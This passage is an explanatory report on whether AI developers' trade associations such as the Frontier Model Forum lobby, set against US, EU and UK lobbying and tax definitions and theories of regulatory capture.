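# AI developers' trade associations: whether they lobby, and how industry expertise shapes AI rules

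## Who speaks for AI developers, and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current ability. They compete for customers and staff, but they often act together on public policy through trade associations, which the firms of one industry fund and govern to pursue their common interests. In the United States, these associations usually have the tax status of a "business league" under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code. Governments that want to write AI rules deal with them regularly, partly because the developers have much of the technical knowledge that the rules require.

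On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new association, the Frontier Model Forum. Confino's Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* called it "what may be the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum describes itself as a 501(c)(6) non-profit that provides public benefits in AI safety and security and "does not engage in lobbying".

These descriptions use different meanings of "lobbying". Confino relied on Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who wrote a book on lobbying and holds that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. Lobbying laws define the term more narrowly. Each covers only the contacts with officials, and the work supporting them, that it requires people to register or report. An association can therefore influence what officials decide without lobbying in the legal sense.

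### The bodies and their members

The Forum is a safety coordination body where competitors pool technical work on shared risks. Its three mandates on frontier AI safety and security are to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science, and help government, academia, civil society and industry exchange information. It focuses mainly on severe dangers to the public, such as AI help with biological or nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

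Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of the six companies. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. For this purpose, a frontier model is one that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Few companies can meet these conditions, and universities, testing organisations and consumer groups cannot.

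The Forum has a small budget, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and most of its output is technical. It has published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as model evaluation and the security of AI agents. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by its founders and several philanthropic donors. One grant helped pay for a 322-question test of how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

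This record fits the Forum's account of itself, but other facts explain why outsiders doubt that account. Four of the six board members in the annual report hold posts in policy, public affairs or global affairs at their companies, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Forum offered in its founding announcement to "help support and feed into" government initiatives, including the G7's work on AI. Its *Publications* page lists five written comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, and testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. Fagan's wide definition would cover all of this, though a lobbying statute might cover little or none of it.

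General technology associations lobby openly. TechNet offers its members federal lobbyists, a team that covers all 50 states, and political action committees, which raise money for candidates. It reports that in 2025 its state team worked on 808 bills and that its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of power than it looks, because most state bills fail anyway and an association that opposes a bill wins whenever the bill fails. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere as members. OpenAI, Google and Amazon sent senior executives to its 2026 lobbying day in Washington, according to TechNet (2026).

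The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), founded in 1972, presses its members' views on officials in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It also goes to court to challenge laws it considers unconstitutional or harmful to innovation. CCIA signed a coalition letter on federal preemption, which would replace states' own AI rules with national law. The conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity (2026) published the letter.

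Members do not always agree with their association. In September 2026 Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that ITI had urged Congress to remove three bills on the export of advanced chips and chipmaking tools from the annual defence bill, and that Anthropic supported all three.

Campaign spending groups try to influence who holds office, while trade associations mostly try to influence the content of rules. Two of these groups took opposite sides in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. Anthropic is among the backers of Public First, which wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After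 $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

One company can use several of these channels at once. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, TechNet and ITI, and its president funds a campaign group. So even if the Forum never lobbies, its members do, and the associations may be dividing the work between them.

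Companies that use AI in their own business, or deployers, have begun to organise separately. The AI Integrators Council, launched in June 2025, brought together software and service firms such as Salesforce, Docusign and Atlassian (Axios, 2025). America's AI Deployer Council followed on 19 November 2026, with seven members from other industries: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, John Deere, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer and United Airlines. *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026) reported their complaint that AI policy had so far left them out. John Bailey, an adviser to the Deployer Council, gave the example that developers must report safety incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that rely on their models, even though those businesses manage much of the resulting risk.

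Bailey also worried that abruptly shutting down a model could endanger companies that have built it into critical systems. The day before the Council's launch, California's governor published recommendations that would let the state order such a shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A developer and a hospital supplier could reasonably want different things from that rule, so the phrase "what industry wants" can mislead.

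A self-regulatory organisation goes further than any of these bodies. It is run by an industry to set and enforce rules for its members, with or without a government supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described plans for one modelled on the body that polices US brokerage firms.

### How a law becomes detailed rules

A statute, a law passed by a legislature, sets out in broad terms who must do what, and sometimes includes a technical number. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds that decide which models count as the most powerful. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training, in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed only the EU threshold. Outsiders can influence a statute by meeting legislators,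 testifying, proposing amendments, funding campaigns or lending their names. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes TechNet, ITI, the AI Integrators Council, Meta and Microsoft.

Statutes leave much open, and agencies fill the gaps with rules. In US federal practice, an agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones before it issues the final text. Agencies in California must now put two recent statutes into practice. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. How independent an auditor must be in practice will depend heavily on the details. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory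 protections for frontier AI. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains that the definitions, thresholds and penalties still have to go through consultation and drafting.

Technical standards sit below agency rules and specify how to do or measure something. They are often voluntary, but a statute, regulator or contract can make them binding by referring to them. In the United States, much of this work runs through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose AI consortium includes developers such as Amazon and Anthropic, the trade association BSA, the testing organisation Apollo Research and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Standards can affect which models a law covers. The effect of a training threshold of 10^26 operations depends on what is counted, for example whether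 the total includes the computation that produced synthetic training data. The Forum published a brief on the subject, *Measuring Training Compute*, in May 2024. A change in the counting method could move a model above or below the threshold without any change to the statute, and far fewer people follow debates about counting methods than votes in a legislature.

A code of practice describes concrete steps companies can take to show that they comply with a law. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models. Companies can comment on drafts, and because they can also refuse to sign the final code, they have some bargaining power that ordinary commenters lack.

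Voluntary commitments are public promises that companies make after negotiating directly with a government, and they require no legislation. In July 2023 the White House announced one such set of commitments from Meta, Amazon, the start-up Inflection and the Forum's four founders. More recently, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. This route gives developers the most direct access to government and everyone else the least, because it requires neither a vote nor a public comment period.

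### Lobbying, influence and harm

Registers, tax filings and statutes can largely show whether an association lobbies. Whether its influence harms the public is a separate and harder question. A registered lobbyist may help the public by persuading legislators to drop a clause that would have made AI systems less safe, while a technical brief that no law treats as lobbying may do harm by leading an agency to set a threshold too high.

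Harmful industry influence is usually called regulatory capture, which means a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on those who make or enforce policy. A bad rule that officials devised on their own is not capture, and neither is influence that leaves the public better off. To show capture, a critic needs some account of what the public interest required and some evidence that industry pressure caused the policy to depart from it.

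Information asymmetry, the gap between what a firm knows about its product and what its regulator knows, makes this especially difficult when influence comes through expertise. Fagan told Confino that the gap is permanent in AI and that "Regulators will always be behind", so lawmakers have no choice but to draw on the companies' knowledge. He said lawmakers still have power because only they can put a rule in place, and he held them, not the companies, responsible for preventing undue influence. But officials who are short of knowledge will have trouble telling sound advice from slanted advice.

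Critics make two accusations against the developers that are in tension. One is that the companies weaken, delay or remove rules, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. The other is that they write the rules themselves. Roark's *It's Time for a Better Vision for American AI Leadership*, an opinion piece urging Democrats to change course, complains that a few technology executives have been "handed the pen to write the rules". There is firmer support for the milder claim that the companies tried to limit regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the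 large technology companies, said Leading the Future sought to "intimidate" lawmakers out of acting at all.

The opposite accusation, entry-barrier capture, is that the leading developers want rules that they can afford to follow and their rivals cannot. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that guardrails themselves were never in dispute and that the dispute "is over who writes them". Cohere is a smaller competitor, so Gomez has an obvious interest in making the charge, but that does not make it false.

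The accusations require different evidence. Evidence of corrosive capture would show that a government adopted weaker rules than it otherwise would have. Evidence of entry-barrier capture would show that costs fall more heavily on small developers than on large ones, without a matching gain in safety. Both accusations can be true of the same rule. If a law required long compliance reports that nobody checked, a start-up might struggle to produce them while Google carried on much as before.

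## Does the law count it as lobbying? Statutes, tax filings and registers

The Frontier Model Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying." This is the easiest claim in the dispute to check because lobbying laws contain clear tests, but those tests differ considerably between laws. The main American lobbying law does not cover a written comment on a draft AI rule, while the EU's definition covers a similar comment sent to the European Commission.

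### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The main US statute is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007. It prohibits very little, but it requires certain organisations to register with Congress and report on their lobbying every quarter. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate keep the register, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains how the Clerk and the Secretary apply the Act, but it has no legal force.

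An association that does its own lobbying must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on "lobbying activities" in a quarter and at least one of its paid employees both makes more than one "lobbying contact" and spends 20 percent or more of working time on lobbying activities over some three-month period.

A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a "covered official" about federal legislation, rules, policies, programmes, contracts or nominations. In Congress, the members and nearly all of their staff are covered officials. The much shorter executive branch list includes the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the five top grades of appointed officials, generals and admirals, and a class of political appointees known as Schedule C employees. It leaves out most career civil servants, including the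 Senior Executive Service, who run much of the government day to day. Career scientists at agencies such as NIST do much of the technical work on AI, and an association's engineer could spend a year persuading them to count training compute a particular way without making a lobbying contact.

The Act also exempts many communications with officials who are covered. These are the exemptions that matter most to AI developers:

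- written comments in a public proceeding, and replies to a Federal Register notice that asks for the public's views
- testimony to a congressional committee, and statements for the record of a hearing
- written answers to an official who has asked for specific information
- remarks made as a member of a federal advisory committee
- speeches, articles and other material that anyone can obtain

Most of these exempt communications leave a public record, so a second disclosure would add little. Written answers to officials, however, may sit in an agency's files for years. An official who does not understand how a safety evaluation works will naturally ask a company that runs them, and the company's written reply does not count as lobbying however much it shapes the official's view. The exemption for communications that a government contract requires has a clearer limit. In the guidance's example,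 a contractor gives an agency technical assistance. Its ordinary technical exchanges are exempt, but attempts to influence policy or win a new contract are not.

"Lobbying activities" is a wider term than "lobbying contact". It covers contacts, coordination with other people's lobbying, and planning, research and background work done with the intention of using it in contacts. Work on an exempt communication can therefore count as lobbying activity. For example, a public comment is not a contact, but the hours spent on it count if the comment supports a contact.

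A lobbyist must meet both the time test and the contact test, as one of the guidance's examples shows. One of a law firm's two lawyers for a client spends 15 percent of her time for that client on lobbying and makes some contacts, while the other spends 25 percent and makes none. Neither meets the definition of a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, whatever it earns from the work. An association could get the same result by having some staff talk to officials and others prepare the material, as long as those who talk to officials spend less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying.

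The spending threshold exempts less lobbying than the other two tests. It has been $16,000 since 1 January 2025, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*, and the law adjusts it every four years. Payments to outside firms and the cost of support staff both count towards it. In another of the guidance's examples, a trade association has to register because it spends $8,500 on a lobbyist and $8,500 on a colleague who only assists. For the Forum, $16,000 was about 2 percent of a quarter's revenue in its 2025 financial year. A body of that size with a real lobbying programme would pass the threshold quickly.

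An association that meets all three tests has 45 days to register. It must then file quarterly reports listing the issues and bills it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, its lobbyists and its approximate spending. It need not name the individual officials or disclose what its lobbyists asked for. Knowingly failing to comply can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and doing so corruptly can bring up to five years in prison.

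### Two associations in the same quarter

Suppose Association A employs a policy lead who works 520 hours in a quarter and spends 130 of them preparing for and holding five meetings with Senate staff about an AI bill. That is 25 percent of the lead's time, above the 20 percent threshold, and the five meetings meet the requirement of more than one contact. Salary, overheads and outside research bring the cost to $30,000, above the $16,000 threshold, so Association A must register. If the second meeting took place on 10 March, the deadline is 24 April, or earlier if A hired the lead to make such contacts.

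The policy lead at Association B spends 260 hours, half the quarter, writing comments on three agency notices, at a cost of $60,000. The lead has made no lobbying contacts, so B does not have to register, even though it has spent twice as much as A and may have had more effect on the final rules.

Now suppose that B's lead also telephones two Senate aides to press the same points, which makes two contacts. If the lead wrote the comments partly to prepare for those calls, all 260 hours are lobbying activity and B must register. If the calls were an afterthought, only the calls and their own preparation count, perhaps ten hours or about 2 percent of the quarter, and B does not have to register. The result depends on what the lead intended while drafting, which nobody outside the association is well placed to know.

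### What tax law adds

US tax law has its own definition of lobbying. Section 501(c)(6) exempts a business league from income tax if it promotes its members' common business interest and does not mainly provide services to individual firms. A league may lobby without limit on matters related to that interest, even as its main activity. Charities under section 501(c)(3), by contrast, can lose their exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of their work.

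The Forum's 501(c)(6) status therefore does not show whether it lobbies. The Forum describes itself as a provider of public benefits, but its tax exemption rests on its members' common business interests. Those interests can match the public's, since a serious accident with one company's model would probably damage the reputation of all six, which gives them all a commercial reason to share safety methods. The members' interests can also differ from the public's, for example over how much a company should have to publish about its tests.

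A company can normally deduct its dues to a trade association as a business expense, which lowers its taxable profit. Section 162(e) of the tax code denies that deduction for lobbying, including the part of the dues that the association spends on lobbying. The association must estimate that part and notify its members, or else pay a "proxy tax" on it at the top corporate rate, now 21 percent.

If Association A kept spending $30,000 a quarter on bills for a year, the total would be $120,000, or 6 percent of $2 million in dues. If four members each paid $500,000 of those dues, each would lose the deduction on $30,000 and pay $6,300 more in tax. If A did not notify them, it would owe a proxy tax of $25,200, equal to the members' combined extra tax. No frontier AI developer would change its plans over $6,300, so the rule works mainly as disclosure.

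For tax purposes, lobbying includes attempts to influence federal or state legislation, campaigns that urge the public to press for or against a bill, and direct contact with a small group of the most senior executive officials about almost any of their decisions. U.S. House of Representatives guidance describes this definition as covering more activities than the Lobbying Disclosure Act but fewer executive officials. For example, testimony in favour of a specific bill is lobbying for tax purposes but exempt from the Act. State lobbying counts for tax purposes but not for federal registration, though states such as California have their own registers. A comment on an agency's draft rule usually counts under neither law, because a rule is not legislation.

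A tax-exempt body reports on all this in its annual return, Form 990, and a supplement called Schedule C. The Forum's first return covers July 2023 to June 2024, and Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' returns, has a copy of the data. The Forum reported revenue of $2,001,096, including $2,000,000 in membership dues, and expenses of $1,026,420. On Schedule C it answered yes to a question about whether its only lobbying spending was in-house and came to $2,000 or less. The answer would be the same whether the Forum spent nothing on lobbying or $1,900. It rules out an outside lobbying firm and implies that none of the $202,278 in legal fees or the $165,105 in advertising paid for lobbying as the tax code defines it. The executive director signed the return under penalty of perjury, as is required for all such returns.

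The return is good evidence for that year but weak evidence for the years since. The Frontier Model Forum hired its executive director in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024, so it had hardly anyone who could have lobbied that year. All five of its published comments and its House testimony came after the year ended. With the usual extension, the return covering that testimony is not due until May 2027. In the meantime, the Forum's own annual report divides its spending into programmes, administration and development, with no separate line for policy work.

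The return also shows that the Forum's voting members control it, each appointing one director. The companies' directors worked an average of one hour a week each for the Forum, without pay. The return classes four of the Forum's five voting directors as independent. On Form 990 this means roughly that a director has no significant pay or business from the organisation itself, so someone who works full time for Microsoft can qualify.

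Whether directors are paid also matters under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, because the Act defines a lobbyist as someone a client pays. When a director from a member company meets Senate staff on the company's behalf, the contact counts as the company's. If the director spoke for the Forum without pay, the meeting would not make them the Forum's lobbyist.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

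The EU's Transparency Register covers activities whose objective is to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run it jointly under a May 2021 agreement, which lists examples including contributions to consultations, events, policy papers, communication campaigns and research. The activity need not involve meeting an official, and there is no minimum for working time or spending, so a position paper from a two-person office can qualify.

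The EU definition has exemptions, one of which resembles the American exemption for written answers. An organisation is not carrying out a covered activity when it replies to a direct and specific request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. The register also excludes people acting in a strictly personal capacity.

Registration is formally voluntary, but the institutions have made it a condition of things lobbyists want, such as meetings with commissioners and senior officials. The Commission's expert forum on frontier AI, set up in 2026, takes organisations only if they are in the register. Individual experts can apply by another route. Mike Sax's application, which is on the website of the app developers' association ACT, uses a form that asks such experts to confirm that they will act in a personal capacity and in the public interest. An expert can sincerely promise this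 and still give advice that reflects an industry's assumptions.

In January 2025 the Commission also began publishing minutes of lobbyists' meetings with about 1,500 officials, up from about 400 who previously had to disclose their meetings (Euronews, 2025). How useful the minutes are will depend on how much they contain, but they provide a check that the American system lacks, because no general US law requires officials to publish whom they meet. To find out whether an association met a particular American official, a reader usually has to rely on the association or file a records request.

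The United Kingdom has one of the narrowest lobbying regimes. A 2014 Act created a register of consultant lobbyists, the people or firms that communicate personally with ministers or permanent secretaries (the top civil servants in each department) on behalf of a paying client. A company's own staff do not have to register. A trade association normally does not have to either, provided that its members fund it and its contact with ministers is only an incidental part of representing them. Contact with special advisers, backbench members of Parliament and junior officials does not require anyone to register. An agency that OpenAI hired to write to a minister would have to register and list OpenAI as a client, but OpenAI's head of policy could send the same letter without anyone registering. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, which often reveal more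 than the register does.

### How the Forum's work fares

The table applies three of these definitions to six activities. The EU column treats each activity as if it were aimed at EU institutions. The first four rows describe activities the Forum has done in public or announced, and the last two are for comparison.

| Activity | Lobbying Disclosure Act | US tax law | EU Transparency Register |
|---|---|---|---|
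| Publishing an issue brief or technical report | Not a contact, but the writing is lobbying activity if staff intend it for use in contacts | No, unless it promotes a view on specific legislation | Yes, if the aim is to influence policy |
| Commenting on an agency's published notice | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Testifying to a legislative committee | No | Yes, if the witness takes a view on a specific bill | Yes, apart from answers to specific requests for facts or expertise |
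| Exchanging threat information among members | No | No | No |
| Discussing a technical standard with career agency staff | No | No | Yes, if the aim is to influence policy |
| Meeting legislators' staff about a bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the Forum's statement is true of all its documented work, because the Act exempts its publications, comments and testimony. Under tax law, the statement is true for the first year, apart from a possible $2,000 or less of lobbying spending. For 2026, the answer depends on whether the Forum's witness in June took a position on a particular bill or spoke about AI security in general. The UK register would not cover any of this work. Under the EU definition, a reply to a Commission consultation would by itself count as covered activity, so an entry for the Forum in the EU register would not contradict its statement in the United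 States.

The Forum's statement that it does no lobbying still goes further than saying it need not register, because a body can make lobbying contacts and remain below the registration thresholds. An association whose director met two senators and spent 5 percent of the quarter on lobbying would not have to register, but it could not honestly claim that it does no lobbying. The Forum's absence from the federal lobbying register would therefore not prove its claim, because it could have stayed below the thresholds or crossed them and failed to report.

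Some of the Frontier Model Forum's work is hard to describe as lobbying under any sensible definition. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists what members exchange under their information-sharing agreement, including weaknesses such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the poisoning of training data. Companies would have good reason to exchange such information even if no government took an interest in AI.

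Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating how dangerous a successful cyber jailbreak is, and lists policymakers among the intended users, alongside developers and security researchers. A regulator that adopted the method would be using the companies' scale to judge how badly the companies' own safeguards had failed, though that scale might well be the best one available. The result of the EU test would depend on whether the Forum published the framework to influence policy or to help people understand a threat, and a single document can easily do both.

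### The division of labour between the Forum and its members

Critics can accept every legal point above and still think the statement misleading. On the day the Forum was founded, Confino described it as an effort by the companies "to craft new regulations and policies". The companies probably don't need the Forum to speak for them, since they have lobbyists of their own. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, who reported working on AI in 2025. In Europe, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have themselves argued for safety standards led by industry, as MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reported. An association can add a common technical position, which carries more weight with officials than one company's opinion.

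Two publications on biological risk, both described in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, illustrate such a position. One, from May 2025, sets out an "emerging industry consensus" on the level of biological capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. The other, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to make public, those to share only with trusted expert networks, and those a company should keep private. Both came out of a Forum programme in which working groups of company staff and outside biosafety experts met every two months. There are sound reasons to keep some results private, since a detailed account of what a model can do with a pathogen could help an attacker. But legislators have also been asking how much AI companies should have to disclose, and the March brief gives an answer that the companies subject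 to such a duty helped write.

If a member's lobbyist then takes the brief to a Senate aide and presents it as the view of the whole industry, the meeting is a lobbying contact, and the member reports it if the member meets the thresholds. The brief itself does not appear in the register. If someone at the Forum had written it for that meeting, the writing would be lobbying activity, because the definition includes coordination with the lobbying of others. The Forum would still not have to register unless one of its own paid staff made more than one lobbying contact. In principle, an association could spend all its time preparing material for its members' lobbyists and never appear in the register.

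There is no public evidence that the Forum wrote either brief for this purpose, and lobbyists' use of a document does not by itself make its publisher a lobbying organisation. Lobbyists often cite university research, for example. The Forum is harder to treat like a university because the companies that lobby pay its dues and appoint its board. However, the briefs are public, so anyone can read them, criticise the thresholds and point out who wrote them, which outsiders cannot do with a private meeting.

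If the Forum registered, the public might learn little more than its spending and a list of issues. It would normally have to list any member that paid more than $5,000 a quarter towards its lobbying and helped to direct it. But the Act exempts members named on the association's public website, unless a member plans or controls a substantial part of the lobbying, which U.S. House of Representatives guidance puts at about 20 percent. The Forum already names its members online, and six companies with equal say would each have about 17 percent.

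On the available record, the Forum's statement that it "does not engage in lobbying" is accurate in the American legal sense. But most readers would probably take it to mean that the Forum stays out of policymaking, when it submits comments and gives testimony, which are lobbying in Fagan's wide sense. It would be more exact to say that the Forum does not privately lobby officials for or against particular rules, but does publish technical advice that it hopes they will use. In the United States, the public mostly has to take the Forum's word that it does no private lobbying, which would happen in meetings and telephone calls.

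## What theory predicts about regulated firms and their regulators

Private meetings leave little evidence, so researchers often have to infer influence from the rules that governments adopt. This requires a theory of how firms get what they want from officials, and economists and political scientists have produced several since 1971. The theories differ mainly in whether firms supply officials with votes and money, with facts, or with staff work that a busy office cannot do itself.

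### Organised producers and scattered voters

The Chicago economist George Stigler opened the modern debate by attacking the belief that governments regulate industries to protect the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and benefit most from it. He assumed that industries, political parties and voters all weigh costs against returns, as they would in a market. Writers on regulatory capture usually start from his article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

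In Stigler's account, an industry can get four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, and enforced prices. He expected industries to prefer controlling entry to receiving money, because a subsidy would attract new firms that claimed a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

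Voters tolerate this because each has little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $2 each and brings six companies $25 million each. The consumers lose $200 million and the companies gain $150 million, so the country is worse off. But fighting over $2 isn't worth a consumer's time, while each company could sensibly spend millions. Elections do not correct this, because voters choose between whole programmes. A politician who opposes every special favour faces determined opposition from each industry and gets little gratitude from everyone else.

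An essay in ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. Small groups organise more easily because members of a large group can leave the work to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, with six members, is a very small group. Stigler also expected organised customers to resist, and he found that American states were less likely to license occupations whose members mostly worked for businesses. On that reasoning, the companies that formed America's AI Deployer Council would be a more serious obstacle to the developers than the general public.

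He expected regulation to hurt firms that had not yet entered the market. His theory does not clearly predict that the largest firms will use rules against smaller ones already in it, because he thought politics gave small firms more weight than the market did. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent.

Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. He studied the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were higher in states with many farm trucks and in states where railways mostly ran long hauls, where trucks could not yet compete. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His results on occupational licensing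 were weaker, and he admitted that they were not robust. An essay in ProMarket on the article's flaws starts with Stigler's phrase "as a rule", which is far too strong. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and its supporting research.

Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, made the theory less absolute. In his model, a politician sets a price and wants support from both producers, who want it high, and consumers, who want it low. The politician raises the price until the support gained from producers no longer makes up for what is lost among consumers. The price therefore ends up between the competitive and monopoly levels, and the industry seldom gets everything it wants. Peltzman also expected politicians to favour producers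 more in slumps and consumers more in booms.

Peltzman later stressed that a rule can do good overall and still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can bear the expense of doing so much more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

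Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument about organised interests to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and partly for that reason he would rather have courts apply general law, such as fraud and negligence law, than have legislatures write AI statutes. This theory alone does not sufficiently support his conclusion, because companies organised well enough to write a statute are also organised well enough to block one, and those that prefer no statute would benefit from legislative restraint.

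### Sincere allies

Moral campaigners sometimes support the same rule as firms that profit from it. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, by the economist Bruce Yandle (1983), named this pattern after two groups that supported laws closing liquor stores on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, faced no legal competition while the stores were closed. A politician could give the Baptists' reasons in public and still count on the bootleggers' support.

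Yandle's model predicts that a rule will pass more easily, and last longer, if it has both kinds of supporter. It also predicts that the details will suit the commercial side, because the campaigners watch whether the stores close and pay less attention to who sells the liquor afterwards. A standard American example is the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke. Environmental groups wanted less pollution, and eastern coal producers wanted power stations to keep buying their high-sulphur coal. The scrubber requirement removed much of the reason to switch to cleaner western coal.

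People who are suspicious of AI developers' support for safety rules often have something like the bootleggers-and-Baptists model in mind, with safety campaigners as the Baptists. The model is a reason to read the details of a rule closely, but not to think the rule is bad, since a company can profit from a rule that the public needs. The scrubbers, for example, did remove sulphur.

### Officials who hide evidence, and officials who need help

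Stigler and Peltzman said little about the difference between the politicians who make a law and the agency that applies it. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modeled this difference with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, but the legislature does not. The agency sometimes obtains proof of those costs, which it can hide but cannot forge. The firm gains most from concealment when the proof would show that it could comply cheaply, because the legislature would then demand more.

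Suppose an official has a test result that would lead the legislature to adopt a rule costing the firm $10 million. The firm cannot pay the official in cash, but it can hold out the prospect of a good job later. If the official gets half the value of what the firm spends on the job, the firm can offer up to $5 million in value for keeping the result quiet. The legislature can offer the official more than that for reporting the result, or it can limit how much the result affects the firm's costs. If the result could change those costs by only $2 million, a reward of just over $1 million would be enough.

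Laffont and Tirole concluded that a sensible legislature will often choose to lower the stakes. The threat of capture then leads to blunt rules that leave officials little discretion, even if nobody ever accepts an improper offer. They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that leaves the legislature poorly informed. An industry therefore has more power if it wants its regulator to know little than if it wants its regulator to know a lot.

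Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) proposes that legislators are short of time and staff, and that lobbyists supply free labour for causes the legislators already support. This would explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste of effort if lobbying worked by buying votes or changing minds. For example, an office might have 100 staff hours a month and divide them equally between AI and housing. If a lobbyist does 40 hours of research and drafting on AI, the office can get 90 hours of AI work done and still spend 50 hours on housing.

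On this account, lobbying changes how hard officials work for a position but not the position itself, so we would expect lobbyists to leave firm opponents alone. Even though nobody has bribed or misled the legislator, the public can lose out if only one side has the resources to provide such help, because that side's allies will get more done. Campaign groups and universities can help their own allies in the same way if they have the staff.

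### Advice from a biased expert

The official in Hall and Deardorff's model already knows which side to support, but regulators of a new technology often don't, and they ask the firms. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an official can learn from an expert whose goals differ slightly from the official's. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, give lobbying as an example of this situation.

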